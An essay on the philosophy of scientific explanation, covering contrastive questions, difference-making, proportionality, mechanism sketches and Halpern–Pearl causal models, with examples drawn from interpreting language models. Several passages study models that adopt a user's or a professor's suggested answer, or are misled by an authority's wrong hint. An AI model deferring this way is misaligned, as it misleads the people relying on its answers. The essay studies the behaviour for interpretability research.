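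Even an explanation of P that is complete in Hempel's sense, with premises that imply P, can fail to answer the contrastive question. In the thermometer example, a typical argument from laws and conditions to the rise of the mercury would explain why the mercury rose rather than fell. It would probably not explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass, because the argument would assume that the glass stayed whole.

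Lipton concedes that "rather than" suggests two things that could not both have happened. He explains that ideally we would compare Smith with a version of himself who did not develop paresis, but we cannot observe one, so Jones stands in. The comparison with Jones holds fixed everything the two men have in common, including similarities that nobody has noticed.

### Contrast as part of causation

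Some philosophers go further and make contrast part of causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) gives Christopher Hitchcock's example of Jane, who smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Hitchcock holds that moderate smoking causes cancer compared with not smoking and prevents it compared with heavy smoking, but is not relevant to cancer in itself. His causal claims therefore have the form "c rather than c\* causes e".

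Jonathan Schaffer adds a contrast to the effect, so that a causal claim takes the form "c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*". If Pablo chooses blue paint rather than red, his choice causes the canvas to be blue rather than red, but not blue rather than green. Schaffer's version also makes sense of absences, which Mill had to include among his negative conditions. When flowers die because a gardener failed to water them, the cause is something that did occur, such as the gardener watching television, contrasted with watering the flowers.

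Defenders of the ordinary two-place view reply that we can just ask whether Jane would have developed cancer if she had not smoked. If she would not have, her smoking caused it. But this test implicitly compares her smoking with one alternative, not smoking at all. Hitchcock's point seems right at least for causes that come in degrees.

It also applies to ablation, where the replacement value serves as c\*. Li and Janson found that a model component's measured importance can depend heavily on that value, so the claim that an attention head caused an answer is incomplete until the researcher says what replaced the head's output.

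### Whether a contrastive answer can be complete

Miller (2018) argues that answering a contrastive question takes much less than giving a full explanation. His review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on more than 250 social science publications, imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. To explain fully why the program labelled a picture as a beetle, an explainer would have to cite everything that makes something a beetle. To explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. Miller concludes that an explainer can answer such a question completely without knowing all the causes of the fact.

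Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". The difference between the two cases, together with everything they share, is enough to produce the outcome, so the answer comes close to Mill's standard without listing the shared conditions. It may also be more useful than the full list. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner receives a complete set of sufficient conditions for the smoke. Many of these are also needed for the engine to run at all, so removing one might only stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to identify the fault.

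But a foil removes only the causes that the two histories share, and many others can remain. Monash invited Lewis because somebody suggested him, others agreed, and the university had the money. Few of these causes would have been in the history of a trip to Oxford, so the complete difference between the two histories also goes back a very long way. This is consistent with Lewis's account, in which contrastive questions are a way for people to indicate what sort of information they want when every feasible answer is partial.

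There may also be several differences at the same stage. Johnson may have beaten Christie because he took steroids and was used to the altitude, despite a worse start. Lipton says that real cases seldom if ever have a single difference, and he leaves open what an explanation must include when several differences work together or against each other. If a complete answer needs all of them, it has the same difficulties as a long list of causes, on a smaller scale.

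A foil also doesn't always determine which difference to mention. In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik asks why a spoonful of salt dissolved in water rather than sinking to the bottom. For most people, a good answer is that sodium, like all alkali metals, has loosely bound outer electrons. A chemist who thought she had already added enough salt to saturate the water knows this, and needs to be told that the water had been warming in the sun and could therefore hold more salt. The best answer for her is different even though the event, its causes and the foil are the same.

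The least helpful foil is the broadest one, that the event did not happen. Someone might use it to make any plain question contrastive, by asking why P happened rather than not happening. Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering this would require all the causes of P. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton adds that the question is too vague, because an event can fail to happen in so many ways. Johnson, for example, could have lost to any of several runners, each for a different reason.

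A contrastive answer can therefore be complete only if the two cases are alike in nearly every respect and the questioner says which stage of the causal history is of interest. Otherwise, the foil rules out some causes but leaves too many to list in full.

With chance events, there may be no causal difference to list. Lewis denies that anyone can explain why a chance process had one result rather than another, because both results would have had the same history. Suppose a language model receives the same prompt twice and answers A once and B once. If the sampling were truly random, there would be no causal difference to report. If it used a pseudorandom generator, the complete explanation would be the generator's state, from which the questioner would learn almost nothing.

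### Who chooses the foil

In conversation, the questioner usually has a foil in mind but often doesn't state it. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. According to Miller, people are good at inferring the foil from wording and tone. A program may have to ask for it, or guess it from what the user would have found normal. Users who state a foil also show which part of the system's behaviour they don't understand.

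Miller's survey includes Van Bouwel and Weber's classification of questions, in which a foil may be another property of the same thing, the behaviour of another thing, or the behaviour of the same thing at another time. Potochnik describes a vervet monkey that runs up a tree when another monkey gives an alarm call. It climbs rather than hiding in the brush because the call means a snake and not an eagle. It climbs this time, though it stayed still last time, because the caller is an adult and not a youngster whose calls it cannot yet trust. Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every question has a hidden foil, and say that people who are curious, rather than surprised, often want an unbroken chain of causes. If they are right, contrast cannot replace the other standards of completeness.

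Harding and colleagues think the explainer should consider what the listener will do with the answer. In their model, a listener is unsure how the world works and has a decision to make. They measure how good an explanation is by how much it helps:

Goodness = expected reward after the explanation − expected reward without it

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby in another thatched house, asks why it burned. He thinks four accounts are equally likely: thatch alone causes such fires, drought alone causes them, both are needed, or either is enough. In fact, both are needed. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to Bob. Keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does.

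The table shows this calculation, assuming Bob takes answers literally and chooses by the softmax formula, with expected rewards in place of token scores.

| What Bob hears | Probability that he replaces the roof | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | −0.38 |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | 73% | −0.27 |
| "Because there was a drought" | 58% | −0.42 |

Both answers are true, and each rules out one of the four accounts, so they are equally informative. But the first helps Bob, while the second leaves him slightly worse off than no answer would, because it makes him think it more likely that thatch is harmless.

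Another of their examples is about what listeners infer from an omission. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. If their friend Alice says "Because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday was not a cause, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. By the same reasoning, people who ask a model why it chose B and get an answer about maize and squash may infer that the professor's opinion had no effect.

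This account gives more guidance than the difference condition on which of several causes to mention, but it relies on strong assumptions. In the examples, the speaker knows all the causal facts and wants only to help. Miller points out that explainers can have other aims, and suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to make users trust a system. Lewis would reject this, because he holds that telling people what they hope to hear has no merit to weigh against its falsehood. It seems safer to use the listener's needs only to choose among true causes.

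A published explanation also has many readers with different decisions to make. For such cases, Harding and colleagues suggest asking instead how well the explanation would help a listener identify a factor that could change the outcome across a range of circumstances.

### Foils in experiments on language models

Researchers who study language models choose the foil themselves. It may be another answer to the same prompt, or the model's behaviour on an altered prompt.

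To compare two answers, they often subtract one logit from the other. In the softmax formula, the probabilities of A and B have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

log(p(B) / p(A)) = z(B) − z(A)

The logit difference thus measures how strongly the model favours B over A, regardless of its other options. (The "gap" that Yao and colleagues measured is one such difference.) Anything that raises both scores equally also cancels out, much as Lewis leaves out causes that would have led to either destination.

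The following invented figures divide the scores of three answers among the parts of a model that produced them.

| Part of the model | A | B | C | B − A | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls facts about farming | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Carries the professor's opinion | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Everything else | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

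The model answers B. If we remove the part that carries the opinion, A overtakes B, but B stays ahead of C by 0.3. If we remove the part that recalls facts, B still leads A by 0.3 but falls behind C by the same amount. The professor's opinion therefore explains why the model chose B rather than A, and the facts about farming explain why it chose B rather than C. A researcher who measured only B − A would find that the facts had no effect. (In a real network, removing one part usually changes what later parts do, so the effects rarely separate this neatly.)

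A logit difference also doesn't measure how probable either answer was. B's logit could be 0.3 higher than A's even if the model was almost certain to decline to answer. The measurement would then help explain a preference between two answers the model would hardly ever give.

When the prompt is altered, the foil is what the model does in a second run, on the new prompt. The choice of new prompt determines which factors remain possible explanations, as in these comparisons with a prompt in which a professor recommends B.

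| Comparison prompt | Differences that remain |
|---|---|
| The question alone | The mention of B, the recommendation and the professor's standing |
| The question, with a line that only mentions B | The recommendation and the professor's standing |
| The question, with a stranger recommending B | The professor's standing |

In a 2026 experiment by Joswin and colleagues, a wrong hint misled Llama-3.1-8B far more when it came from a physician than from a first-year student. The explanation for the errors depends on which prompt we compare with the physician's. Compared with a prompt that has no hint, the obvious cause is the hint. Compared with the student's prompt, which contains the same hint, the cause is the physician's rank. The second comparison shows that the hint's effect depends on who gives it, whereas a reader who saw only the first could wrongly conclude that any hint would have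 done the same.

Changing the prompts can also change which internal parts appear to be causes. Chen and colleagues found a partly different set of influential heads when "Are you sure?" replaced a user's stated opinion. This is weaker evidence about foils, because the new wording changed the behaviour under study as well as the comparison.

Running a model twice comes close to the ideal experiment that Lipton thought impossible, because it compares a system with itself. The weights are identical in both runs, so neither they nor the training that produced them can explain a difference between the runs. To find causes in training, researchers need a different foil, such as the earlier versions of each model that Yang and colleagues tested.

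If two prompts differ by one sentence, that sentence is the complete difference between the inputs. But if it comes at the start of the prompt, it can alter the network's activations for every token after it, in every layer that follows. Most of these changes may not affect the answer, and researchers need interventions like those of Chen and colleagues to find the ones that do.

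## How much detail can be left out

When a rock breaks a window, the rock's exact mass, speed and angle affect how many pieces of glass there are and where they land, but the window would still have broken if any of these had been slightly different. Choosing a foil doesn't settle whether to mention such details, because an explanation of why the window broke rather than staying whole could still give the rock's speed to six decimal places. Philosophers therefore also need a standard for how much detail to give about the causes an explanation includes.

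### Keeping only the difference-makers

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed such a standard in *Depth* (2008), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. His procedure starts with premises that state every physical influence on the event, however slight, and together imply that the event occurred. The argument must run from cause to effect, so it can't explain the rock's speed by working backwards from the broken glass. The explainer then goes through the premises one by one, deleting any that aren't needed to imply the event and making the others less specific wherever the event would still follow. The explanation is what remains when nothing more can be deleted or made less specific.

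The table applies this to the window, with invented figures.

| Premise at the start | What the procedure does with it |
|---|---|
| A 412.7-gram rock flew at the pane at 14.83 metres per second | Weakens it to "a rock flew at the pane with a momentum of at least 3 kilogram-metres per second" |
| The pane was 4.02 millimetres thick, with its molecules in a particular arrangement | Weakens it to "the pane was ordinary glass, at most 6 millimetres thick" |
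| The moon pulled slightly on the rock | Deletes it |
| Nothing stopped the rock on its way | Keeps it |

The last premise has to stay because a rock that somebody catches breaks nothing, so at least one of Mill's negative conditions survives.

An explanation that passes this test is complete in a new sense, in that it includes all the difference-makers and nothing else. Railton's ideal explanatory text would also contain details such as the moon's pull and the exact thickness of the glass. Strevens would leave such details out of an explanation of why the window broke, but would include many of them if the question were why it broke into exactly 37 pieces.

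The same applies to the invented figures in the professor example. We need the exact sizes of A's lead without the hint and of the professor's push to explain why B's probability was about 57 percent, but we only need to know that the push was larger than the lead to explain why the model gave B a higher probability than A.

Strevens also uses his distinction to defend idealisations, the deliberate falsehoods that scientists put into their models. A physicist might treat the rock as a perfect sphere. If its shape made no difference to whether the window broke, the falsehood does no harm, and it tells other physicists that they can ignore the shape. (A reader who doesn't know the convention might still take the sphere literally.)

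### How far the weakening can go

"The push was larger than A's lead" nearly restates the outcome, which suggests that the procedure can remove too much detail. In the window example, a sonic boom would also have broken the pane, so the procedure could weaken "a rock hit the pane" to "a rock or a sonic boom hit the pane", and eventually to "something happened that was enough to break the window", which explains almost nothing.

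Strevens prevents this with a condition he calls cohesion. A premise may cover different processes only if they are neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. Impacts by slightly heavier and slightly lighter rocks are neighbours, but a rock's impact and a sonic boom are not, so the explanation has to mention the rock.

Critics find the condition vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens accepts that aircraft wings made of materials that differ in flexibility are similar enough to share an explanation. But suppose Billy and Suzy throw near-identical rocks at a bottle, and Billy's breaks it just before Suzy's arrives. Strevens has to treat these two throws as too different to share an explanation, or Suzy's throw would count as a cause of the breakage. These judgements may be right, but it is hard to see what general rule they follow.

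The condition also conflicts with some scientific practice. Biologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations to describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall. The equations apply to lions and zebras as well as to spiders and flies, although the physical processes are very different. Strevens replies that biologists take for granted how each predator catches its prey and explain the rest. He accepts such explanations but thinks that filling in what they take for granted would deepen them. Potochnik objects that biologists seem content with the equations as they are.

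Magnets and fluids are a harder case for Strevens's procedure of removing detail. They behave alike near certain critical temperatures and pressures, and physicists explain the similarity by showing that most of the physical differences between them are irrelevant. This looks like Strevens's procedure, but the resulting explanation covers systems that are not obviously physically similar.

The demand behind cohesion is reasonable. If very different processes keep producing the same result, people will want to know why. Chen and colleagues found that a user's stated opinion and the question "Are you sure?" influence a model through partly different attention heads. "The user put pressure on the model" would cover both cases, but it might group together two rather different processes. This seems a good reason to look for a further explanation, but not to reject the general one as incomplete.

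### What-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward approaches relevance through interventions. In his account, an explanation states how the effect depends on its causes and what values those causes actually had, so we can work out what the effect would have been if the causes had been different. In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) calls questions that can be answered this way "w-questions", short for "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

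The electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire is an example. Its strength is

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the distance halves the field, and doubling the charge doubles it. Physicists derive the formula from Coulomb's law, which describes the force between charges, together with the shape of the wire. They can use the same law to work out what the field would have been if the wire had formed a loop. The wire's colour doesn't come into the explanation, because painting the wire would change nothing. The birth control pills drop out for the same reason.

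By this test, some explanations are deeper than others. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body as v = gt, where g is a constant and t is the time since its release. Newton's law of gravitation also shows how the fall would have differed if the earth had been heavier, or if the body had started much further from the ground. An explanation does not become deeper just by covering more kinds of system. Someone who explains the pressure of a gas by Boyle's law and then adds Galileo's law has also covered falling bodies, but has explained nothing more about the pressure.

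In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that if an explanation is better whenever it answers more what-if questions, then the more detailed of two explanations that describe the same system at different levels will always be better. Suppose a car speeds up because the driver presses the accelerator. An explanation that treats the engine as a black box can answer questions about pressing the pedal harder or not at all. An explanation that also describes the engine can answer those questions and show what would have happened if the connection between the pedal and the car's speed had failed. The same reasoning applies to the parts of the engine, and to their parts. By this standard, explanations in biology, psychology and economics are always worse than explanations in physics.

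### Causes that are just enough for their effects

Woodward suggested that less detailed explanations can be better when their causes are proportional to their effects, an idea that comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A proportional cause is just specific enough to produce its effect. Yablo imagines a pigeon that pecks at targets of any shade of red and at no others. When it pecks at a scarlet target, "the target was red" seems a better explanation than "the target was scarlet", because the pigeon would also have pecked at a maroon one.

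An earlier definition of Woodward's required each change in the cause to go with a change in the effect. As Franklin-Hall points out, this doesn't rule out the scarlet explanation. We can define a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each change in the variable goes with a change in whether it pecks. We can do the same for any event that has causes, by pairing the exact state that led to the event with some other exact state that would have prevented it.

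One possible repair is to require the variable to cover every circumstance in which the effect would or would not occur. The scarlet–cyan variable fails because it omits every other colour. But the pigeon would also peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum electrically, so the variable that covers the most circumstances is "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation". An explanation that cites this list covers more cases than one that cites only the red target, but we learn less from it about what made the pigeon peck. Franklin-Hall calls this "explanatory hypoxia", after the shortage of oxygen at high altitudes.

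This resembles Strevens's difficulty with sonic booms, but Woodward answers it without appealing to fundamental physics. He treats the colour, the tickling and the stimulation as separate variables because an experimenter can change each without changing the others. Blindfolding the pigeon stops the colour from having any effect but doesn't change the effect of tickling. A single combined variable cannot represent this difference, so separate variables let us answer more what-if questions. Woodward adds that this reasoning applies to the pigeon's general behaviour. If the target alone caused a particular peck, tickling is arguably irrelevant to that peck.

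Woodward also replaces his definition of proportionality. Under the new one, the better explanation is the one that shows more fully what the effect depends on, without implying dependencies that don't exist. He separates falsely claiming a dependence from failing to represent a real one, which matches the distinction between falsehood and omission. He thinks "the scarlet colour caused the pecking" is true but omits the fact that other reds would also have caused it.

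### When a coarse description is enough

Woodward's first reply to the argument about the engine is that an explanation answers a what-if question only if someone actually shows how the outcome depends on what is being varied. In the mid-1950s, the physicist Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped to create the theory that describes the electrons involved. Even if that theory implied superconductivity in principle, nobody had shown what superconductivity depended on. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later did, and won the Nobel Prize for it.

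This reply is weaker when applied to a language model. Nobody can calculate the stock market's behaviour from particle physics, but anyone with a model's weights can change the prompt, run the whole computation and see the new answer. The most detailed description can therefore be used in practice to answer what-if questions, one run at a time, but it contains no statement of the pattern across runs.

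Woodward's second reply works even if the detailed explanation is available. Suppose X is a coarse variable (whether the target is red), Y is a finer one (its exact shade) and E is the effect (whether the pigeon pecks). Y is irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if all of the following are true:

- Some interventions on X change E.
- Some interventions on Y change E.
- Once X has a fixed value, no further change to Y that is consistent with this value changes E.

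Replacing a blue target with a scarlet one makes the pigeon peck, so the exact shade is relevant. But once we know that the target is red, the exact shade tells us nothing more about whether the pigeon pecks, since replacing scarlet with maroon changes nothing. Philosophers say that redness "screens off" the exact shade from the pecking. The shade might still help explain something else, such as how hard the pigeon pecks.

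Woodward claims only that the coarse explanation is no worse than the detailed one. A table listing every shade and whether the pigeon pecks at it would be longer than necessary, but it would represent the same dependence. Strevens's procedure would remove the individual shades. Woodward's weaker claim is easier to defend, because someone who already has the full table would seem to gain only convenience by losing it.

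Screening off is demanding because every variation in the fine detail has to be irrelevant. Suppose researchers think a model follows a suggestion because of the rank of the person who made it. They could keep the rank at "professor" and vary the name, the university and the subject. If the answer never changes, they can leave these details out. If the model follows professors from Stanford but not from other universities, the explanation must also include the university. Testing two or three names would not be enough, because another name might change the answer.

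Complete screening off may be rare. Woodward says that the temperature and similar properties of a gas almost completely screen off the positions and movements of its molecules. *Autonomy generalised* extends his idea to partial cases, in which the coarse facts make only some of the finer details irrelevant. Woodward also warns that there may be no suitable coarse variable. Whether a neural network's behaviour has a short explanation therefore depends partly on the network, and researchers may not find one however hard they look.

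### How omitting detail can add information

The opposing preferences for detail and for generality create what Strevens calls the Goldilocks problem of deciding what level of detail is just right. Bradley (2018), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that both preferences come from a single preference for more information. An explanation has a base, which states particular facts, and a link, which connects such facts to what is being explained. Adding detail has opposite effects on the amount of information in these two parts.

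Bradley's example is an orchestra conductor who becomes annoyed when Bob coughs, and would have been just as annoyed if anyone else had coughed.

| Part of the explanation | Less informative | More informative |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Someone coughed | Bob coughed |
| Link | If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed | If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed |

Bradley concludes that the best explanation is that Bob coughed and the conductor is annoyed whenever anyone coughs, which mentions Bob in the base but not in the link. Removing Bob from the link adds information because the link then covers everyone and not just Bob, while removing him from the base loses information.

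A more general word doesn't always make an explanation more informative. Bradley says that, in explaining a death from swallowing cyanide, "all substances in the cyano group are deadly" is more informative than "cyanide is deadly". But if "poison" simply means anything that disturbs an organism, "poisons are deadly" is less informative than either. Saying that a model adopted a user's answer because the model is sycophantic has a similar weakness if "sycophantic" just means that it tends to adopt users' answers.

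The distinction between base and link is useful, and it suggests that a good explanation of a model's output would give the details of the particular prompt, followed by the most general pattern that the evidence supports. But a preference for information cannot be the whole standard. "Bob coughed and it was raining in Peru" is more informative than "Bob coughed", and explains the conductor's annoyance no better. Some test of relevance, such as Woodward's, seems necessary to exclude details like the rain, though Bradley's account gives relevance no role of its own.

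The philosopher Elliott Sober also thinks that extra detail does little harm, because at worst an explanation "explains too much". He suggests that the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that any one carcinogen accounts for only some cases of the disease, while smoking makes a difference in all or most of them. Knowing the carcinogen might well help a doctor explain one patient's cancer, but it would help less in explaining why the disease is common among smokers.

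### Mechanism sketches

Biologists often explain what a system does by describing its mechanism, that is, its parts and how they work together. Many philosophers who study such explanations, known as the new mechanists, believe that they need a good deal of detail. The dispute over how much has centred on a model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. It describes the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell when charged particles cross the cell's membrane. For sodium, the current is

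I = g m³h (V − E)

where V is the voltage across the membrane, E is the voltage at which the sodium current stops, and g is the membrane's greatest capacity to let sodium through. The numbers m and h lie between 0 and 1 and represent how much of this capacity is available at a given moment. Hodgkin and Huxley chose equations for m and h that fitted their measurements. They did not know which molecules opened and closed the channels through the membrane, or how.

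For this reason, the philosopher Carl Craver called the model a mechanism sketch. He contrasted such sketches with an "ideally complete description" of a mechanism, which would include everything relevant. Lindley Darden, another mechanist, warns in a passage that Bradley quotes that filler terms can hide the gaps in a sketch and make it look complete. Words such as "processes" and "encodes" can easily do this when someone describes part of a neural network.

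Critics took Craver to mean that more detail is always better. Kohar (2018), in *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts*, quotes two versions of this criticism. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that mechanists wrongly treat every additional accurate detail as an improvement. Arnon Levy argues that mechanists have no category for models that leave out structure on purpose, and so mistake useful abstractions for unfinished descriptions.

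Craver denies holding this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports his reply that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists omit details for legitimate practical reasons. This answers the charge that he wants scientists to publish every detail, but it doesn't fully answer Levy, who thinks abstraction can improve the explanation itself.

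Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, say that a model of a mechanism must describe some of its internal structure, but need not describe all of it. They also say that this requirement does not apply to every explanation. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain why, without mentioning molecules. But repeating the law does not explain why gases follow it. That explanation has to describe the molecules. In the same way, "this model defers to professors" can help to explain why the model answered B, but not why it defers to them.

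### Norms of completeness for mechanisms

Craver and David Kaplan later replied to the critics by defining relevance relative to a contrast. As Kohar quotes their definition, the complete mechanism for P rather than P′ consists of all and only the factors constitutively relevant to that difference. They call this Salmon-completeness, after Wesley Salmon. Other things being equal, a model with more relevant details about this mechanism explains the contrast better. Adding accurate but irrelevant details does not improve the explanation.

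This standard is close to Strevens's, but it adds a foil and considers parts of a mechanism instead of physical influences. In the invented table of scores for answers A, B and C, an account that left out the part that recalls facts about farming could be a complete explanation of why the model chose B rather than A, but not of why it chose B rather than C.

The definition still leaves open how far down relevant detail goes. Three descriptions of a gas show the difficulty:

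| Description | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | Pressure, volume and temperature |
| Statistical | The motions of large numbers of molecules |
| Most detailed | The exact forces between the molecules |

Mechanists usually want more than the thermodynamic description of a gas and are satisfied with the statistical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they could not stop there if "relevant" covered everything whose variation would make any difference at all, since changing the exact forces would make some difference to the gas's behaviour. Specifying a contrast helps, because the forces may matter to a tiny difference in pressure but not to a large one, but it won't always exclude the lowest level. The explanation could also stop where a coarser description screens off the remaining detail, making it irrelevant.

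In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists rightly want to exclude explanations that use the wrong parts, but have no general rule for doing so. Her example is a nerve cell that receives chemical signals at one end and releases them at the other. Textbooks explain this through membrane channels and the movement of charged particles. Someone could instead divide the cell into four equal lengths and say that a change in each quarter causes a change in the next, or could describe every atom. These two alternatives describe real causes and real parts, but they seem to be poor explanations. A layer-by-layer explanation of a language model faces a similar objection, because a layer may not be a useful unit for the behaviour in question.

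Kohar objects that defining mechanisms by contrasts produces too many of them. One can ask why a car is travelling at 90 kilometres per hour rather than at 88, at 80 or not at all, and the list of possible foils is endless. If each contrast has its own mechanism, the car has an unlimited number of mechanisms, many of which consist of exactly the same parts. Scientists instead use one model of a system to answer many contrastive questions.

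He proposes keeping a single mechanism for each phenomenon and applying the norms of completeness to descriptions of it. Contrasts enter only when someone uses such a description to answer a question. They answer by naming some of the actual components and saying what would have had to replace them to produce the foil. An engineer doesn't need a complete description of the engine to explain why the car is moving rather than standing still.

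Kohar's proposal usefully separates what researchers know about a system from what they need to tell a particular questioner. Railton made a similar separation when he treated completeness as a goal for a field of research. Craver and Kaplan could accept this separation without conceding much, by saying that each contrast picks out a subset of one mechanism's parts. But both versions leave open how finely to divide the mechanism into parts.

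### Testing completeness by simulation

Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, proposes a way to test whether an explanation is complete. Researchers build a mathematical model from the parts they know about and the quantities they have measured, then run it as a simulation. If the simulation doesn't produce the behaviour they want to explain, the explanation is missing something or contains a mistake. If it does, they have evidence that the known parts are enough to produce the behaviour.

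Hodgkin and Huxley had done something like this decades earlier. They measured the currents while holding the voltage across the membrane at fixed levels, then used their equations to calculate what would happen when it was free to change. The calculated pulse had roughly the shape and speed of a real one. Their model therefore does well on a test like Baetu's, even though Craver calls it a sketch. The two verdicts are compatible because the currents are enough to explain the pulse but don't explain how the channels open and close.

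A successful simulation shows at most that the parts are sufficient to produce the behaviour. It could include a part that does nothing, just as a valid argument can include the premise about the birth control pills. To find such parts, researchers would have to remove each one in turn and see whether the behaviour still occurs, which is an experimental version of Strevens's procedure. A simulation may also reproduce the behaviour with the wrong parts if researchers can freely adjust enough quantities they haven't measured.

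The opposite error, leaving out too much, is harder to detect. Some parts make a difference only when others fail, like the three attention heads that can stand in for one another. A simulation with only one of those heads might match the network on every ordinary prompt, even though it omits two heads that would take over if the first stopped working. Researchers would discover the omission only by disabling the same head in both the simulation and the network and comparing the results.

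## Explanation defined in structural causal models

Several of these standards depend on someone's judgement. Applying Strevens's requires deciding whether two processes are physically similar, and applying Lipton's requires deciding whether two events correspond. A program that searches for explanations needs definitions it can apply without such judgements. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) provides such definitions, and other researchers have applied versions of them to neural networks.

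### Variables, equations and contexts

In a structural causal model, variables represent the facts of a situation, and equations specify how some variables depend on others. The remaining variables get their values from outside the model. A context is a choice of values for these outside variables. Given a context, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

Suppose two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and the forest burns down. Let A₁ be 1 if the first arsonist drops a match and 0 if not, let A₂ be the same for the second arsonist, and let F be 1 if the forest burns down. The context determines what each arsonist intends to do. Halpern and Pearl consider two possible equations for F:

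- Either match is enough: F = 1 if A₁ = 1 or A₂ = 1.
- Both matches are needed: F = 1 only if A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 1.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. If we set A₁ to 0, the forest still burns down under the first equation (because A₂ = 1) but not under the second.

Only variables that have equations can be causes. If a modeller makes the dryness of the wood part of the context, it therefore cannot appear in any explanation. Halpern and Pearl accept that a fact can be a cause in one model of a situation and not in another. They regard this as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model is better. A neural network has exact equations, but researchers still have to decide whether the variables should be words, sentences, attention heads or individual activations.

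### Actual causes

An obvious test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. This test fails in two kinds of case. In preemption, one cause produces the event before another can. Suppose two fires are advancing on a house, and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Without fire A, fire B would have burned the house down, so the test wrongly implies that fire A was not a cause. In overdetermination, two causes both act and each is enough alone, as when two lit matches are dropped in a forest and either would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned if only one match had been removed, so neither match passes the test.

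Halpern and Pearl apply the test under a contingency, which means holding certain other variables at chosen values. Informally, a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if three things are true:

- The facts and the event all occurred.
- Under some permitted contingency, changing the facts would have prevented the event.
- No smaller set of facts passes the same test.

The original definition allows contingencies that did not occur, within limits. It therefore counts the first match as a cause even when either match alone is enough to start the fire, because the fire would have depended on the first match if the second arsonist had not used his. In 2015, Halpern narrowed the definition so that a contingency can only hold variables at their actual values. *Contrastive Explanation* and the later work on neural networks use this version.

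The narrower definition gives the right answer about the house if the model has a variable for whether each fire reached the house while it was standing. If we hold fixed that fire B did not reach the standing house, and remove fire A, the house survives, so fire A was a cause. Removing fire B makes no difference whatever we hold fixed. But if the model includes only which fires started and whether the house burned down, the two fires play identical roles in its equations, so we could not tell them apart using any definition that relies on the equations.

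When either arsonist's match is enough to burn down the forest, the fire has two causes under the original definition. Under the 2015 definition, it has one cause with two parts, because the forest survives only if we take away both matches. The number of causes an event has therefore depends on the definition as well as on the choice of variables.

Whether something counts as a cause depends on how the explanandum is worded. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest that lightning set on fire in June. The forest would have burned in May if heavy rain had not fallen in April. In their model, the rain is a cause of the forest burning in June, but not of the fact that it burned.

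### Four conditions for an explanation

The definition of a cause assumes that all the facts are known. Explanations are for people who don't know all of them, so Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to a listener, whose knowledge they represent by the set of contexts the listener thinks possible. A fact, or a combination of facts, explains an event to this listener if it meets four conditions:

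1. The event occurs in every context the listener thinks possible, so the listener already accepts that it happened.
2. In each of these contexts where the proposed explanation is true, it is a cause of the event, though it may include unnecessary parts.
3. No smaller part of it meets the second condition.
4. The listener thinks it might be true and might be false.

The third condition forbids listing every relevant factor. "The first arsonist dropped a match and sneezed" fails because the sneeze is unnecessary. When either match is enough, "both arsonists dropped matches" also fails, even though both matches set trees alight. Adding a relevant factor can therefore disqualify an explanation, whereas Salmon considers an explanation defective if it omits one. A good explanation on this account is short, and the fourth condition shortens it further by removing whatever the listener already knows.

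What the listener knows can also change the kind of information an explanation gives. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example about Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear about his job, while someone who already knows about his job needs to hear about the link between asbestos and cancer. The general definition covers the second listener by letting an explanation include statements about the causal model itself.

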